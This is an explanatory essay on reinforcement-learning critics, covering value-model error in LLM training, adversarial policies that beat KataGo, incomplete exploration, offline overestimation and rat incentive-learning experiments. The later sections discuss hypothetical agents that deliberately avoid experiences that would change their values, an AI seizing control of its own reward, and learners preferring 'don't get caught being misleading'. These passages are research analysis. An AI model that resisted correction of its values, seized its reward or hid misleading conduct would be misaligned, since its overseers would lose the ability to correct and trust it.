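In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger critics would be more accurate. They froze the actor so that the true values stayed the same, then trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict them, with ten runs for each size. The average error hardly changed with size, but results at the same size varied sharply from run to run.

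They suspect the usual design is at fault. A standard critic reads the unfinished answer and outputs a number in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Some value functions probably need more steps of computation than that, however large the model is. This theoretical result concerns constructed cases, so it doesn't prove that ordinary mathematics problems need the extra steps. To test the idea, they built a critic that writes out its reasoning before scoring the chance of success from 0 to 10, and gave it the actor's size and recent success rate. Its error was lower than the standard critic's at every size and fell as the model grew.

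The reasoning critic was also better at picking the best of several candidate continuations:

| Candidates | Chance | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The reasoning critic was also more accurate outside mathematics, the subject both critics had trained on. On a set of general science questions, its mean squared error was 0.030, against 0.058 for the standard critic. If Shan and colleagues are right about the cause, much of the standard critic's error came from a limit on what that kind of network can compute, rather than from a proxy, noise or missing data. Their experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause, because the reasoning critic also had extra information about the actor and was trained differently.

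They also used GPT-5 to estimate the values without training it for the task. Its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 could presumably follow the mathematics and judge whether the reasoning was good, but the value of a partial solution depends on how often this particular model would finish it correctly, and GPT-5 had no information about that.

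Policies trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.90% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.39% for policies trained with Yuan and colleagues' repaired critic and 50.22% for those trained with GRPO, which has no critic. The gain is small, and each iteration with the reasoning critic takes about 2.1 times the computation of standard PPO.

#### Critics that add up changes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether critics' estimates at least rise when an answer is getting better and fall when it is getting worse. They stopped answers at nine points, estimated the true value at each from 128 completions, and checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. The PPO critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one answer, the model found that sin²x = 0 and then wrongly stated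 that x = 0 was the only solution. The probability of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Some of this is measurement noise. With 128 completions, a measured value near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the difference between two such values has a standard error of about 0.06, so even a perfect critic would disagree fairly often with the measured direction of small changes. But in a separate test with a frozen actor, Wang and colleagues kept just the changes that stood out from the noise, and the standard critic still scored only 51.19%.

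Their repair uses the fact that the value of an unfinished answer is a probability of success. Each new token is then a piece of evidence, and by Bayes' rule

log-odds after the token = log-odds before it + log(P(token | success) / P(token | failure))

The two probabilities are the chance that the token appears next in an answer that eventually succeeds and the chance that it appears next in one that eventually fails. If the value is 0.5 and the next token is three times as likely in answers that succeed as in answers that fail, the odds of success go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the value rises to 0.75. A standard critic estimates each value separately, while the new critic outputs one number per token and adds the numbers up to get the log-odds of success. Both learn from the same final rewards.

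With the actor frozen, this raised accuracy in predicting the direction of change from 50.70% to 52.71%, and from 51.14% to 53.94% for the clearer changes. The policies' average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose much more, from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The large gain from such a small repair is surprising, but the overall accuracy of the critic's estimates matters as well as their direction of change. In the main experiments, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate, so the policy benefits when the estimates are closer to the true values. On AIME problems, they were closer at every point measured. Still, a critic that gets the direction right 54% of the time is far from tracking reward step by step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rewards that arrive only at the end, which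 makes it mainly a problem of noise, and they don't identify any feature that the critic follows instead.

Training with a bad critic can give worse results than training without one. *WCM* (2026) reports that one actor-critic method for robot control first improved in unfamiliar settings, then got worse as training continued. When the researchers replaced every value estimate with zero, the robots did better in unfamiliar settings than robots trained with the critic that had similar skill in familiar ones. The critic had probably overfitted to the familiar settings, which points to missing data, but this test could not show what the critic had learned to rely on.

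### Go programs that lose to weak players

The program KataGo plays Go far better than any human. Its network has a policy head, which suggests moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. The value head learns by predicting who will win games that KataGo plays against itself. KataGo chooses a move by searching many possible continuations, guided by both heads.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One version got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule about passing stopped this. The next version led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo considered 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when KataGo considered 10 million. Amateurs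 can easily beat this opponent, so it did not beat KataGo by playing Go well.

These win rates are indirect evidence about the value head. A poor suggestion from the policy head might explain a loss without search, but a search of 10 million positions gives the program many chances to detect the danger. It still lost often, which suggests that the value head misjudged positions with a ring in them. The head may still have been accurate about its training games. If neither side in self-play has learned to attack a ring, a player with a vulnerable ring will usually go on to win, so a high estimate is correct. The same position is worth much less against an opponent that can attack the ring, and the training data lacked games against such opponents.

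KataGo's developer then supplied some of the missing data by starting a small share of self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions with rings. The retrained program defended well against the original attack. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new opponents against it. One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move. Another used a larger, more oblong ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions. A third won 91% of games at 512 positions with an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

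Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest attacker. The final program could beat all the earlier attackers, but the attacker from the last round still won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% at 512 positions, though more search weakened this attack. In the second defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the type of network was to blame, but ring attacks beat that too.

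They now suspect that self-play caused the original weakness, because a program that only plays an opponent who reasons as it does has little reason to explore unusual positions, and so would lack data on them. But missing data can't fully explain the later failures, because the nine rounds included many games with rings. The program learned to handle those rings, then lost to rings that had a slightly different size or shape, or other stones inside. Human players find all of these about equally easy to deal with.

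## Rewarding outcomes the learner has never experienced

KataGo's value head probably overrated positions that rarely came up in self-play. A critic can also rate an unfamiliar outcome too low, as in the corridor example, where the learner never opened the side door from B to the reward of 100 in room D. *Incomplete exploration* is training in which the learner never visits some situations, possibly very rewarding ones, either by accident or because it avoids them.

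### How a critic estimates what it has not met

A critic that stores its values in a table keeps its starting guess for room D. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, made this precise for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state and takes the highest of these as the value of the state. When the learner has only a fixed record of past experience, its estimates converge to the correct values for a slightly different environment, in which any action missing from the record ends the episode and gives the starting guess as its reward. If the guess for the side door is 50, the learner will always rate B at 50 and A at 45, even if the room is empty.

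*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move towards a constant, close to the one that would minimise training error if the input were ignored. For a critic trained on squared error, that constant is the average return in training. If its estimates followed this pattern, a critic trained equally often on A, B and C would estimate about 9 for a very unfamiliar room, whether the room held a reward of 100 or a penalty of 100. This is only a tendency, and a room that shares some features with a familiar one may get a very different estimate, just as the two-weight critic's estimate for a wall without a coin was 8.

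Learners can extrapolate better than this. Salt-deprived rats, for example, seem to value a taste they had previously only disliked. But the information they use must come from a source other than a reward for the outcome itself.

### A large reward that training misses

Suppose a reward lies at the end of five unusual actions, and the learner takes each of them 1% of the time. It completes the path about once in ten billion attempts. With 200 million attempts, a number equal to the steps the CoinRun agents trained for, it would have about a 2% chance of finding the reward even once. Completing four of the five actions earns nothing, so near misses do not raise any estimate along the path.

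Training can make the discovery even less likely, because as the actor learns to collect the rewards it already knows, it takes other actions less often. If the probability of each unusual action falls from 1% to 0.5%, the learner completes the path once in 320 billion attempts on average. Even after a success, if each unusual action still has a 1% probability, one-step temporal-difference learning needs about another 100 million attempts to carry the value back one more state, unless the system replays stored experience or learns from full returns.

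The difficulty depends heavily on where the rewards are. With a small reward after the second action, the learner would find that reward in about 10,000 attempts and could learn to take the first two actions reliably. Finding the other three would then take about a million more, for a total of roughly a million attempts instead of ten billion. A large reward is therefore most likely to stay undiscovered when nothing on the way to it brings a reward, or when the early steps are penalized.

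### Why untested options look too good

A learner usually has many untested options, and it compares them. Suppose ten actions are each worth 5, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. No single estimate is biased, but the learner picks the highest, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high:

| Actions compared | True value | Average of the highest estimate |
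|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 10.0 |

Q-learning then passes the error back. Its target for an action is

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all the actions available there. With ten actions and γ at 0.9, an excess of 3.1 in one state adds 2.8 to the target for the state before it. If every state on a long path added a fresh excess of 3.1, the total would approach 3.1/(1 − 0.9), or 31. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two steps, in which maximisation selects the optimistic error and learning from later estimates spreads it. With a fixed dataset, the selected action may also be one that the data never cover.

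Fujimoto and colleagues showed how serious this can be in tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents learned at the same time, from the same data and with the same actor-critic algorithm, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable, while those of the agent in control were steady. A general shortage of data can't explain the difference, because both agents had the same data. The agent without control came to favour actions that the other agent seldom took, and it never observed their results.

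In another test, the agent learned from a million steps recorded by an expert. It soon began to choose actions the expert had not taken, because the critic rated them highly. The estimates grew without limit, and the agent failed to learn the task. The same problem occurred with a much more varied record, made by adding large random changes to another agent's actions. These results are compatible with the drift towards a constant, because that drift describes typical predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and the agent picks actions with unusually high estimates. The critic's training targets also include its own estimates, so the average it drifts towards can rise.

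An agent that can act on its estimates can correct some of its errors. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets less than it expected and lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that optimistic errors can even be useful in this setting, because they lead the agent to places it knows little about. Underestimates are harder to correct because the agent is less likely to try an action it underrates. If one of the ten actions is really worth 20 but has an estimate of 3, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will test the overrated ones, lower their estimates to 5, and never try the best one. So the lasting errors of an agent that gathers its own experience tend to be underestimates, provided that it survives testing the overestimates.

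#### Remedies and what they cost

Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the agent to actions like those in the data. A generative model produces actions that resemble the recorded ones, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one the critic rates highest. They also trained two critics and gave more weight to the lower estimate. They proved that the tabular version of the method, in finite environments without randomness, does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the record.

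Most later methods follow related ideas. *SMAC* (2026) sorts them into those that train the policy to stay near the data, those that keep the policy's untested choices out of the critic's targets, and pessimistic methods that lower the critic's estimates for untested actions. Conservative Q-learning, which *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on, is a pessimistic method whose training objective for the critic penalises high estimates of unfamiliar actions that the current policy favours. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead forms the critic's targets from actions whose estimates are less uncertain. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) leaves the critic's training unchanged and focuses on how the actor uses the estimates.

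None of these methods gives the critic the true value of an untested action. Pessimism makes the learner less likely to choose something disastrous, but also less likely to open the door to room D. That tradeoff is sensible for a robot or a medical system that cannot safely experiment. Letting the agent experiment afterwards is not a simple fix. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained on fixed data usually get much worse when they first start to learn from their own actions.

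### What the convergence theorems require

There are theorems that guarantee correct values in the end, and people sometimes take them as evidence that a reinforcement learner will come to pursue reward itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard one for Q-learning. In an environment with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, a table of estimates converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if two conditions hold:

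- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rates for each action add up to infinity, so that they can overcome any starting guess, while their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise dies away. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy this.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that if the guarantee applied to people, their learning algorithm would force them to become drug addicts. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world gives a reward of 1,000, the journey takes 30 unrewarded steps, and γ is 0.9. At the start of the journey, the drug is worth 1,000 × 0.9³⁰, or about 42, while staying at home for a reward of 1 per step is worth 10. The optimal policy is therefore to set off, and the learner finds it once the drug's value has spread back along the route. Most people don't set off, because they have never tried the drug and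 no value has spread back from it. Turner adds that an AI that tried every action would quickly destroy itself, so general-purpose learners in the real world will not explore in this way and the theorems do not apply to them.

A proof by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, supports the second part of this. They studied agents that are sure to become optimal eventually in any environment that a computer program could describe. Such an agent has to keep trying every course of action, because if it tried one only finitely many times, it would fail in an environment that looks identical up to that point but in which one more try brings the maximum reward for ever. Suppose that some course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, and that the opportunity to take it keeps coming back. The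 agent's chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. The agent can avoid this only if the opportunity stops coming back. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost most of its options. The proof assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximum reward for ever.

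As an alternative, they designed an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a person. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's, but it leaves out whatever the mentor never tries.

Turner's argument removes a reason for thinking that a critic must end up matching reward everywhere, but it does not show that a critic will fail to do so. A learner that extrapolates well can correctly estimate an outcome it has never experienced. Turner's illustration also involves value iteration, which computes values from a known model of the environment and doesn't need to visit any states. A learner with an accurate world model and an accurate reward predictor could work out the drug's value without trying it, as PlaNet does when it adds up predicted rewards for imagined sequences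 of actions. For such learners, the question is whether the reward predictor is right about places the learner has never been, and the theorem for Q-learning does not address that.

### Avoiding a reward on purpose

A learner may have good reasons to leave an option untried. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is an even chance that this time will never come. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives 1, and one try raises the expected discounted average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give 1 drops to about 1%, and another try would lower the expected average to 0.46 or less. The ideal agent therefore stops trying the second action, and may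 permanently miss a large reward even though it aims to get as much reward as possible.

In a discussion of Turner's essay, Byrnes described a different reason, which can apply even when the agent is sure that the reward would be large. He later named it *deliberate incomplete exploration* in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), an essay on hypothetical AI systems with general abilities and brain-like learning. His everyday example is that he has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. (Cases like this make it hard to say what a person values, since an AI that went by their reward function might conclude that they want heroin.)

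Suppose an actor-critic agent has learned to value tidy rooms, and its world model predicts that pressing a certain button would bring a huge reward. The model also predicts that this reward would raise the critic's estimate for pressing the button, so the agent would spend its time pressing it and the rooms would stay dirty. The critic gives this predicted future a low score because its current estimates favour tidy rooms. The agent therefore never presses the button, and no temporal-difference error arises to change the estimate.

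This requires an agent that can predict how training would change it and cares about distant results. Byrnes compares such an agent to a man in the middle of a long disarmament project who refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He considers resistance to such changes a strong default but not a certainty, because people often welcome changes in what they want as they get older. He also stresses that avoidance can help or hurt the programmer, because it protects whatever the agent values at the time. If that is a bad proxy, the agent will avoid the experiences that would correct it. Those values may depend on the order of its training or even on the random seed.

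The prediction also depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit. Someone in the discussion imagined an agent that likes raspberries and expects a high reward for getting blueberries, and noted that alignment researchers had made opposite predictions about it. It might avoid blueberries so that it doesn't start wanting them, or it might collect them so that training leaves its liking for raspberries intact. Byrnes answered that the first prediction suits algorithms that update the critic as events happen, because the critic then learns to associate the reward with blueberries. The second suits algorithms that update a whole policy at the end of an episode, somewhat as evolution selects whole organisms. In these algorithms, a high score preserves everything that contributed to it, including the liking for raspberries. An agent would need to know a good deal about its own training to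 tell which prediction applied.

### When reward and task differ everywhere

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the same discussion that incomplete exploration would often lead an agent to value the task instead of the reward. He thought this required reward and task to agree perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Byrnes replied that they need to agree only in the first examples. If the agent came to value the task at that stage and could already plan ahead, it could then avoid situations where the two diverge.

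Christiano accepted this for environments where reward and task performance agree almost perfectly, except in rare cases where the reward is very high and very little of the task is done, such as when an AI takes control of its own reward. He found it less plausible where the two always differ slightly. For example, when people rate an AI's answers, the AI can almost always get a slightly higher rating by working out which answer the rater will like most. The AI then has no special situation to avoid, because every answer provides some evidence of the difference.

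Byrnes answered that a slightly higher reward doesn't settle the matter, because other features of training, such as regularization, can favour a policy that earns less. Regularization means adding a penalty, often on the size of the weights, to discourage complicated solutions. A small example shows when this would work. Suppose raters give a good answer 10, plus 0.2 if it sounds more confident than it should and minus 0.2 if it sounds less confident, and that both happen equally often. Let w be the critic's weight on overconfidence. Without a penalty, training leads to w = 0.2. With a penalty of λw², it minimises

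(0.2 − w)² + λw²

which gives w = 0.2/(1 + λ). The weight shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero. With a penalty of λ|w|, the result is w = 0.2 − λ/2, which reaches zero when λ is 0.4, and the critic then ignores overconfidence completely.

| Penalty | Weight on overconfidence | Extra value for 100 times as much overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 20 |
| w² | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 × \|w\| | 0 | 0 |

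The last column concerns answers the system has never produced. The critic in the first row learned from ordinary answers to rate extreme overconfidence highly. Avoiding extreme answers in training would not have prevented this, so Christiano's objection is correct here. Byrnes's reply is correct in the bottom row, where the penalty outweighs what the critic would gain in accuracy. A larger difference between reward and task would need a larger penalty, which might also remove things the designer wants the critic to learn.

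It is less clear that small differences would teach a critic to value taking control of the ratings, because doing so is not a more extreme form of sounding confident. The critic might learn separate corrections for confidence, length and flattery, and still have no estimate for taking control. Or it might learn a single general feature, such as what the rater will reward, which would cover that case too. The objection is much stronger if training produces the general feature, but the discussion gave no evidence about which is more likely.

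Avoidance is therefore most plausible for something like an addictive drug, where the difference is large, confined to situations the learner can recognise in advance, and under the learner's control. It is much less plausible for a chatbot being trained on human ratings, because the developers choose the prompts and the differences appear in ordinary answers. Regularization could favour the task in that setting, but it could equally favour a proxy. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes himself doubts that the intended goal is usually the simpler one. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require modelling what the other person believes, but he expects a learner to pick up the second first because it is more directly connected to that person's annoyance.

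## Evidence from animals on unfamiliar rewards

Animals also learn from experience what to expect, and experimenters can control that experience closely. Hunger, thirst and salt deficiency are especially useful because they can greatly change how much a food is worth to an animal. An experimenter can let a rat taste a food in only one bodily state, then change the state and see whether the rat acts on the food's new value before tasting it again.

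### Dopamine and prediction error

The case for comparing part of the brain to a critic rests largely on dopamine neurons in the midbrain. The textbook chapter *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* lists three ways their firing resembles the temporal-difference error. They fire more after an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably precedes the reward, they respond to the cue instead of the reward. If an expected reward doesn't arrive, their firing drops. In 2022, Amo and colleagues recorded the response moving gradually backwards from the reward to the cue during training, much as value spread from C to A in the corridor example.

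A stricter test uses an effect called blocking. In 2001, Waelti and colleagues taught animals that cue A came with a reward and cue B did not. They then presented A with a new cue X, and B with a new cue Y, and rewarded both pairs. If the animal adds up the values of the cues it sees, A already predicts the whole reward, so the error for A and X is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0 and X gains no value. B predicts nothing, so the first error for B and Y is 1 and Y gains value. During the paired training, the animals' dopamine neurons responded to the reward after B and Y but not after A and X. The animals later responded more strongly to Y than to X. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) then showed that this dopamine signal is a cause of learning, because animals learned about the blocked cue when the researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons during the paired training.

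X came with the reward every time X appeared, but it gained little value because the animal had already learned about A. A coin could likewise gain little value if a learner already relied on the wall.

Some researchers doubt that brains store values at all. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) summarises their objections, which are that the evidence for value signals in the brain is weaker than it once seemed and that animals may not compare options on a single numerical scale. Several researchers have therefore preferred policy-gradient models, which adjust the actor directly. Fox and Loewenstein reply that these models do not store a value function but still need values to learn. In REINFORCE, for example, the learner changes the probability of each action according to the return that followed it, and that return is a one-off estimate of the action's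 value. They suspect that common experiments have hidden this, because when a single choice leads straight to a reward, reward and value are the same number. They would rather question the assumptions behind the idea of value, such as exponential discounting, because if those are false, value in the usual sense may not exist.

A brain that worked like REINFORCE would store no value estimate that could be right or wrong about an unfamiliar food. The dopamine response to a cue before any reward arrives suggests that the brain does store some prediction. But a rat that keeps pressing a lever may have a high estimate for the food or just a strong tendency to press. Behavioural experiments therefore show what the whole animal can work out, and are less direct evidence about its critic.

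### Rats that had to taste the food first

Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues ran many experiments on what they called incentive learning, in which an animal learns how good a food or drink is in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) alternated 32 rats between a day of thirst and a day of free access to water for six days. Half the rats drank a flavoured sugar or starch solution on the thirsty days, and the other half drank it on the days with free water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution.

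Half of each group then got unlimited water, and the next day every rat had 30 minutes with a lever that no longer delivered anything. Withholding the solution is essential, because a rat that tasted it during the test could learn its new value immediately.

| State when first given the solution | State in the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
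| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

The group at 40% differed reliably from the other three, which did not differ reliably from one another. With only eight rats per group, the exact percentages are not very informative. But rats that had only drunk the solution while thirsty kept pressing as though they still needed it. When the lever worked again, the rats with plenty of water pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to their training (71 and 77%, against 96 and 85%), so the solution was worth less to them.

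A second experiment ruled out a general loss of interest in the test box. Each rat had drunk one solution while thirsty and another while not, and learned to press a lever for one and pull a chain for the other. Twelve of the 36 rats never learned to pull the chain and were excluded. In a test without thirst, the remaining 24 worked less for the solution they had drunk when not thirsty. The rats must have known which action produced which solution and used what they had learned about each solution.

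These rats overvalued a drink. Balleine also found rats undervaluing a reward, which is closer to the problem of the unopened door. *Animal emotion* describes how he trained well-fed rats to press for a new food and then made some of them hungry. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. In earlier work by Dickinson and Dawson, hungry rats learned to work for sugar water and for food pellets. When later made thirsty, they favoured the sugar water only if they had drunk it while thirsty before.

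Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, list similar results for warmth, sex and drugs. They also cite a finding that rat pups deprived of food did not look for any unless they had previously eaten while deprived. Lopez and colleagues describe an example with an unpleasant outcome. Rats that had learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room kept avoiding it in a cold room until they had felt its heat there.

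### A salt cue that rats approached at once

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, got the opposite result with salt. They trained 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

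The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that produce the hormonal signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, although none of them had yet tasted salt in the new state. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever and almost none in the third lever, so the drugs had not just made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

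Later that day the rats received the strong salt solution again and licked their lips and paws, as rats do with pleasant tastes, 40 times as often as on any earlier day. That night they drank 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml normally. Several days later, with their salt levels restored, they partly resumed avoiding the lever. Their latest experience of the strong solution had been pleasant, so this second change also contradicted what they had most recently learned.

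The sample was small, but the change was large and nearly all the rats showed it. Robinson and Berridge caution that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a lever as attractive. That would not explain why the third lever stayed unattractive.

A simple temporal-difference critic would have failed this test. Suppose a squirt of salt is worth −4 to a normal rat and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the estimate for the salt lever is −3.98, and it is unchanged when the lever first appears to the salt-deficient rat. If every squirt were now worth +4, the estimate would not become positive until the seventh squirt. Giving the critic an input for salt deficiency would not help, because that input was zero throughout training and its weight never changed.

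The result also complicates the standard account of dopamine. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. Fos levels in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons were more than 450% above normal in salt-deficient rats that saw the salt lever. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, note that salt deficiency alone produced no significant rise there. They infer that dopamine may carry values the brain has just worked out, as well as values it learned from past rewards. Fos measures activity too coarsely to show whether the neurons were signalling a temporal-difference error.

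### Why the results differ

Burton and Balleine attribute the difference to separate systems for cues and actions. A cue such as the salt lever is linked to the brain's systems for hunger, thirst and other needs, so a change in need immediately changes the animal's response to the cue. The value of an action's outcome comes instead from the feelings the animal had when it consumed that outcome, so the animal has to consume it again in the new state before its value changes.

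Drug experiments give this some support. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues found that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped a cue from increasing approach and lever pressing. Dayan and Berridge say that incentive learning proceeds normally under such drugs. But dopamine's role in the response to salt is not settled. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of dopamine neurons, did not change animals' appetite for salt itself.

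The division between cues and actions also has an exception. To get food in Balleine's experiments, a rat had to press a lever and then open a flap. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Opening the flap is also an action, yet it changed with hunger even though the rats had not tasted the food again. The flap might, however, have smelled of food and acted as a cue.

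In *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, Byrnes thinks the result depends on how soon the animal expects the food. In his account, the brain learns to predict both value and bodily events such as a salty taste. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem compare the predicted taste with the body's current needs and make the prospect attractive or repulsive. The salt lever came out only eight seconds before the squirt, so the prediction of salt was strong. A rat at a food lever has to press it, walk to the flap and open it, and Byrnes suggests that predictions of taste fade over such a sequence much faster than predictions of value. The rat then has to rely on its old value estimate alone. A follow-up experiment in 1995 fits this account, since tasting the food in the new state had only a slight effect on actions that led almost immediately to food and a larger effect on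 earlier ones.

Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls. The thought of watermelon still attracted him from a distance, and he felt the learned disgust only when he was close to eating it.

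In Dayan and Berridge's explanation, the rat uses a model of the world. From the lever it predicts the specific taste of salt, and then it works out what that taste is worth in its present state. The specific prediction is necessary because a stored value of −4 contains no information about whether the lever goes with salt, bitterness or an electric shock. Without that information, the brain could not have raised the value of the salt lever and left the sugar lever alone. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes the change in value with a formula whose simplest form is

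new value = learned value + log κ

where κ is 1 in the state in which the animal learned and larger when the need is greater. If the learned value is −4, raising κ to about 3,000 adds 8 and gives +4. Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped to develop the formula, point out that it describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it.

Besides a world model, the rat needed the information that salt is good for a salt-deficient animal. A model built entirely from experience would contain only unpleasant memories of strong salt, and searching them would confirm that the lever was bad. The missing information was most plausibly inborn, because wild animals often run short of salt and can die from the shortage. Dayan and Berridge cite a study in which rats without a neocortex still changed their response to learned salt cues when they became salt-deficient. The evaluation can therefore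 work without the part of the brain most associated with complex planning, which fits Byrnes's account well.

Rats seem to be born valuing salt when they are deficient in it, but they learn which other tastes signal it. They have sought out sour or bitter drinks that experimenters had once mixed with salt, even though the drinks no longer contained any.

It is less clear how many steps ahead such an evaluation can work. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which newly salt-deficient rats pressed harder on a lever they associated with salt or went back to a place where they had tasted it. In other experiments they cite, rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it again. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that a rat at a lever may have an estimate of the food's new value but be unsure of it. Habit would then control its behaviour until tasting the food made it more confident.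 If so, the rats in the incentive-learning experiments had a new estimate but were not yet confident enough to act on it. The results so far do not exclude this, and more than one of these explanations may be correct.

### Self-stimulation

Wild rats must often have needed salt, but they would never have encountered electrical stimulation of the brain as a reward. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to switch on a brief current. With the electrode in certain places, especially the septal area, the rats pressed repeatedly, although the current relieved neither hunger nor thirst. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, a later study that helped narrow down the cause, mice pressed a lever for laser light that activated their dopamine neurons directly. When the laser was off, they immediately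 pressed less, whereas animals working for food usually slow down gradually once the food stops. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that the light came every 10 seconds unless a mouse pressed, the mice learned to press less.

Stimulation of this kind may train a critic without any ordinary reward. If it acts like an extra reward of 1, the estimate for the lever rises to 1 and stops there, because the temporal-difference error is then zero. If it instead forces the error to be 1 on every press, regardless of the estimate, the estimate never stops rising. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would reach 10 after 100 presses.

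The rats began to seek the current only after they had received it, as one would expect from incomplete exploration. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a rat that has never had the current has no information that the lever will produce it or that it will feel good. Even a perfect reasoner in its position would have no reason to press. To show that brains can't value such a reward in advance, an experimenter would have to give the animal that information first and see whether its behavior changed. This is hard to do with rats, whereas people can be told about a drug they have never taken.

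### What carries over to artificial critics

The incentive-learning results are what we would expect from a critic trained only on rewards the agent has received. Suppose a robot is rewarded for charging when its battery is low but not when it is full, and the battery was never low in training. Its critic has learned to value the charger at about zero, and may still do so the first time the battery runs down, even if the battery level is one of its inputs.

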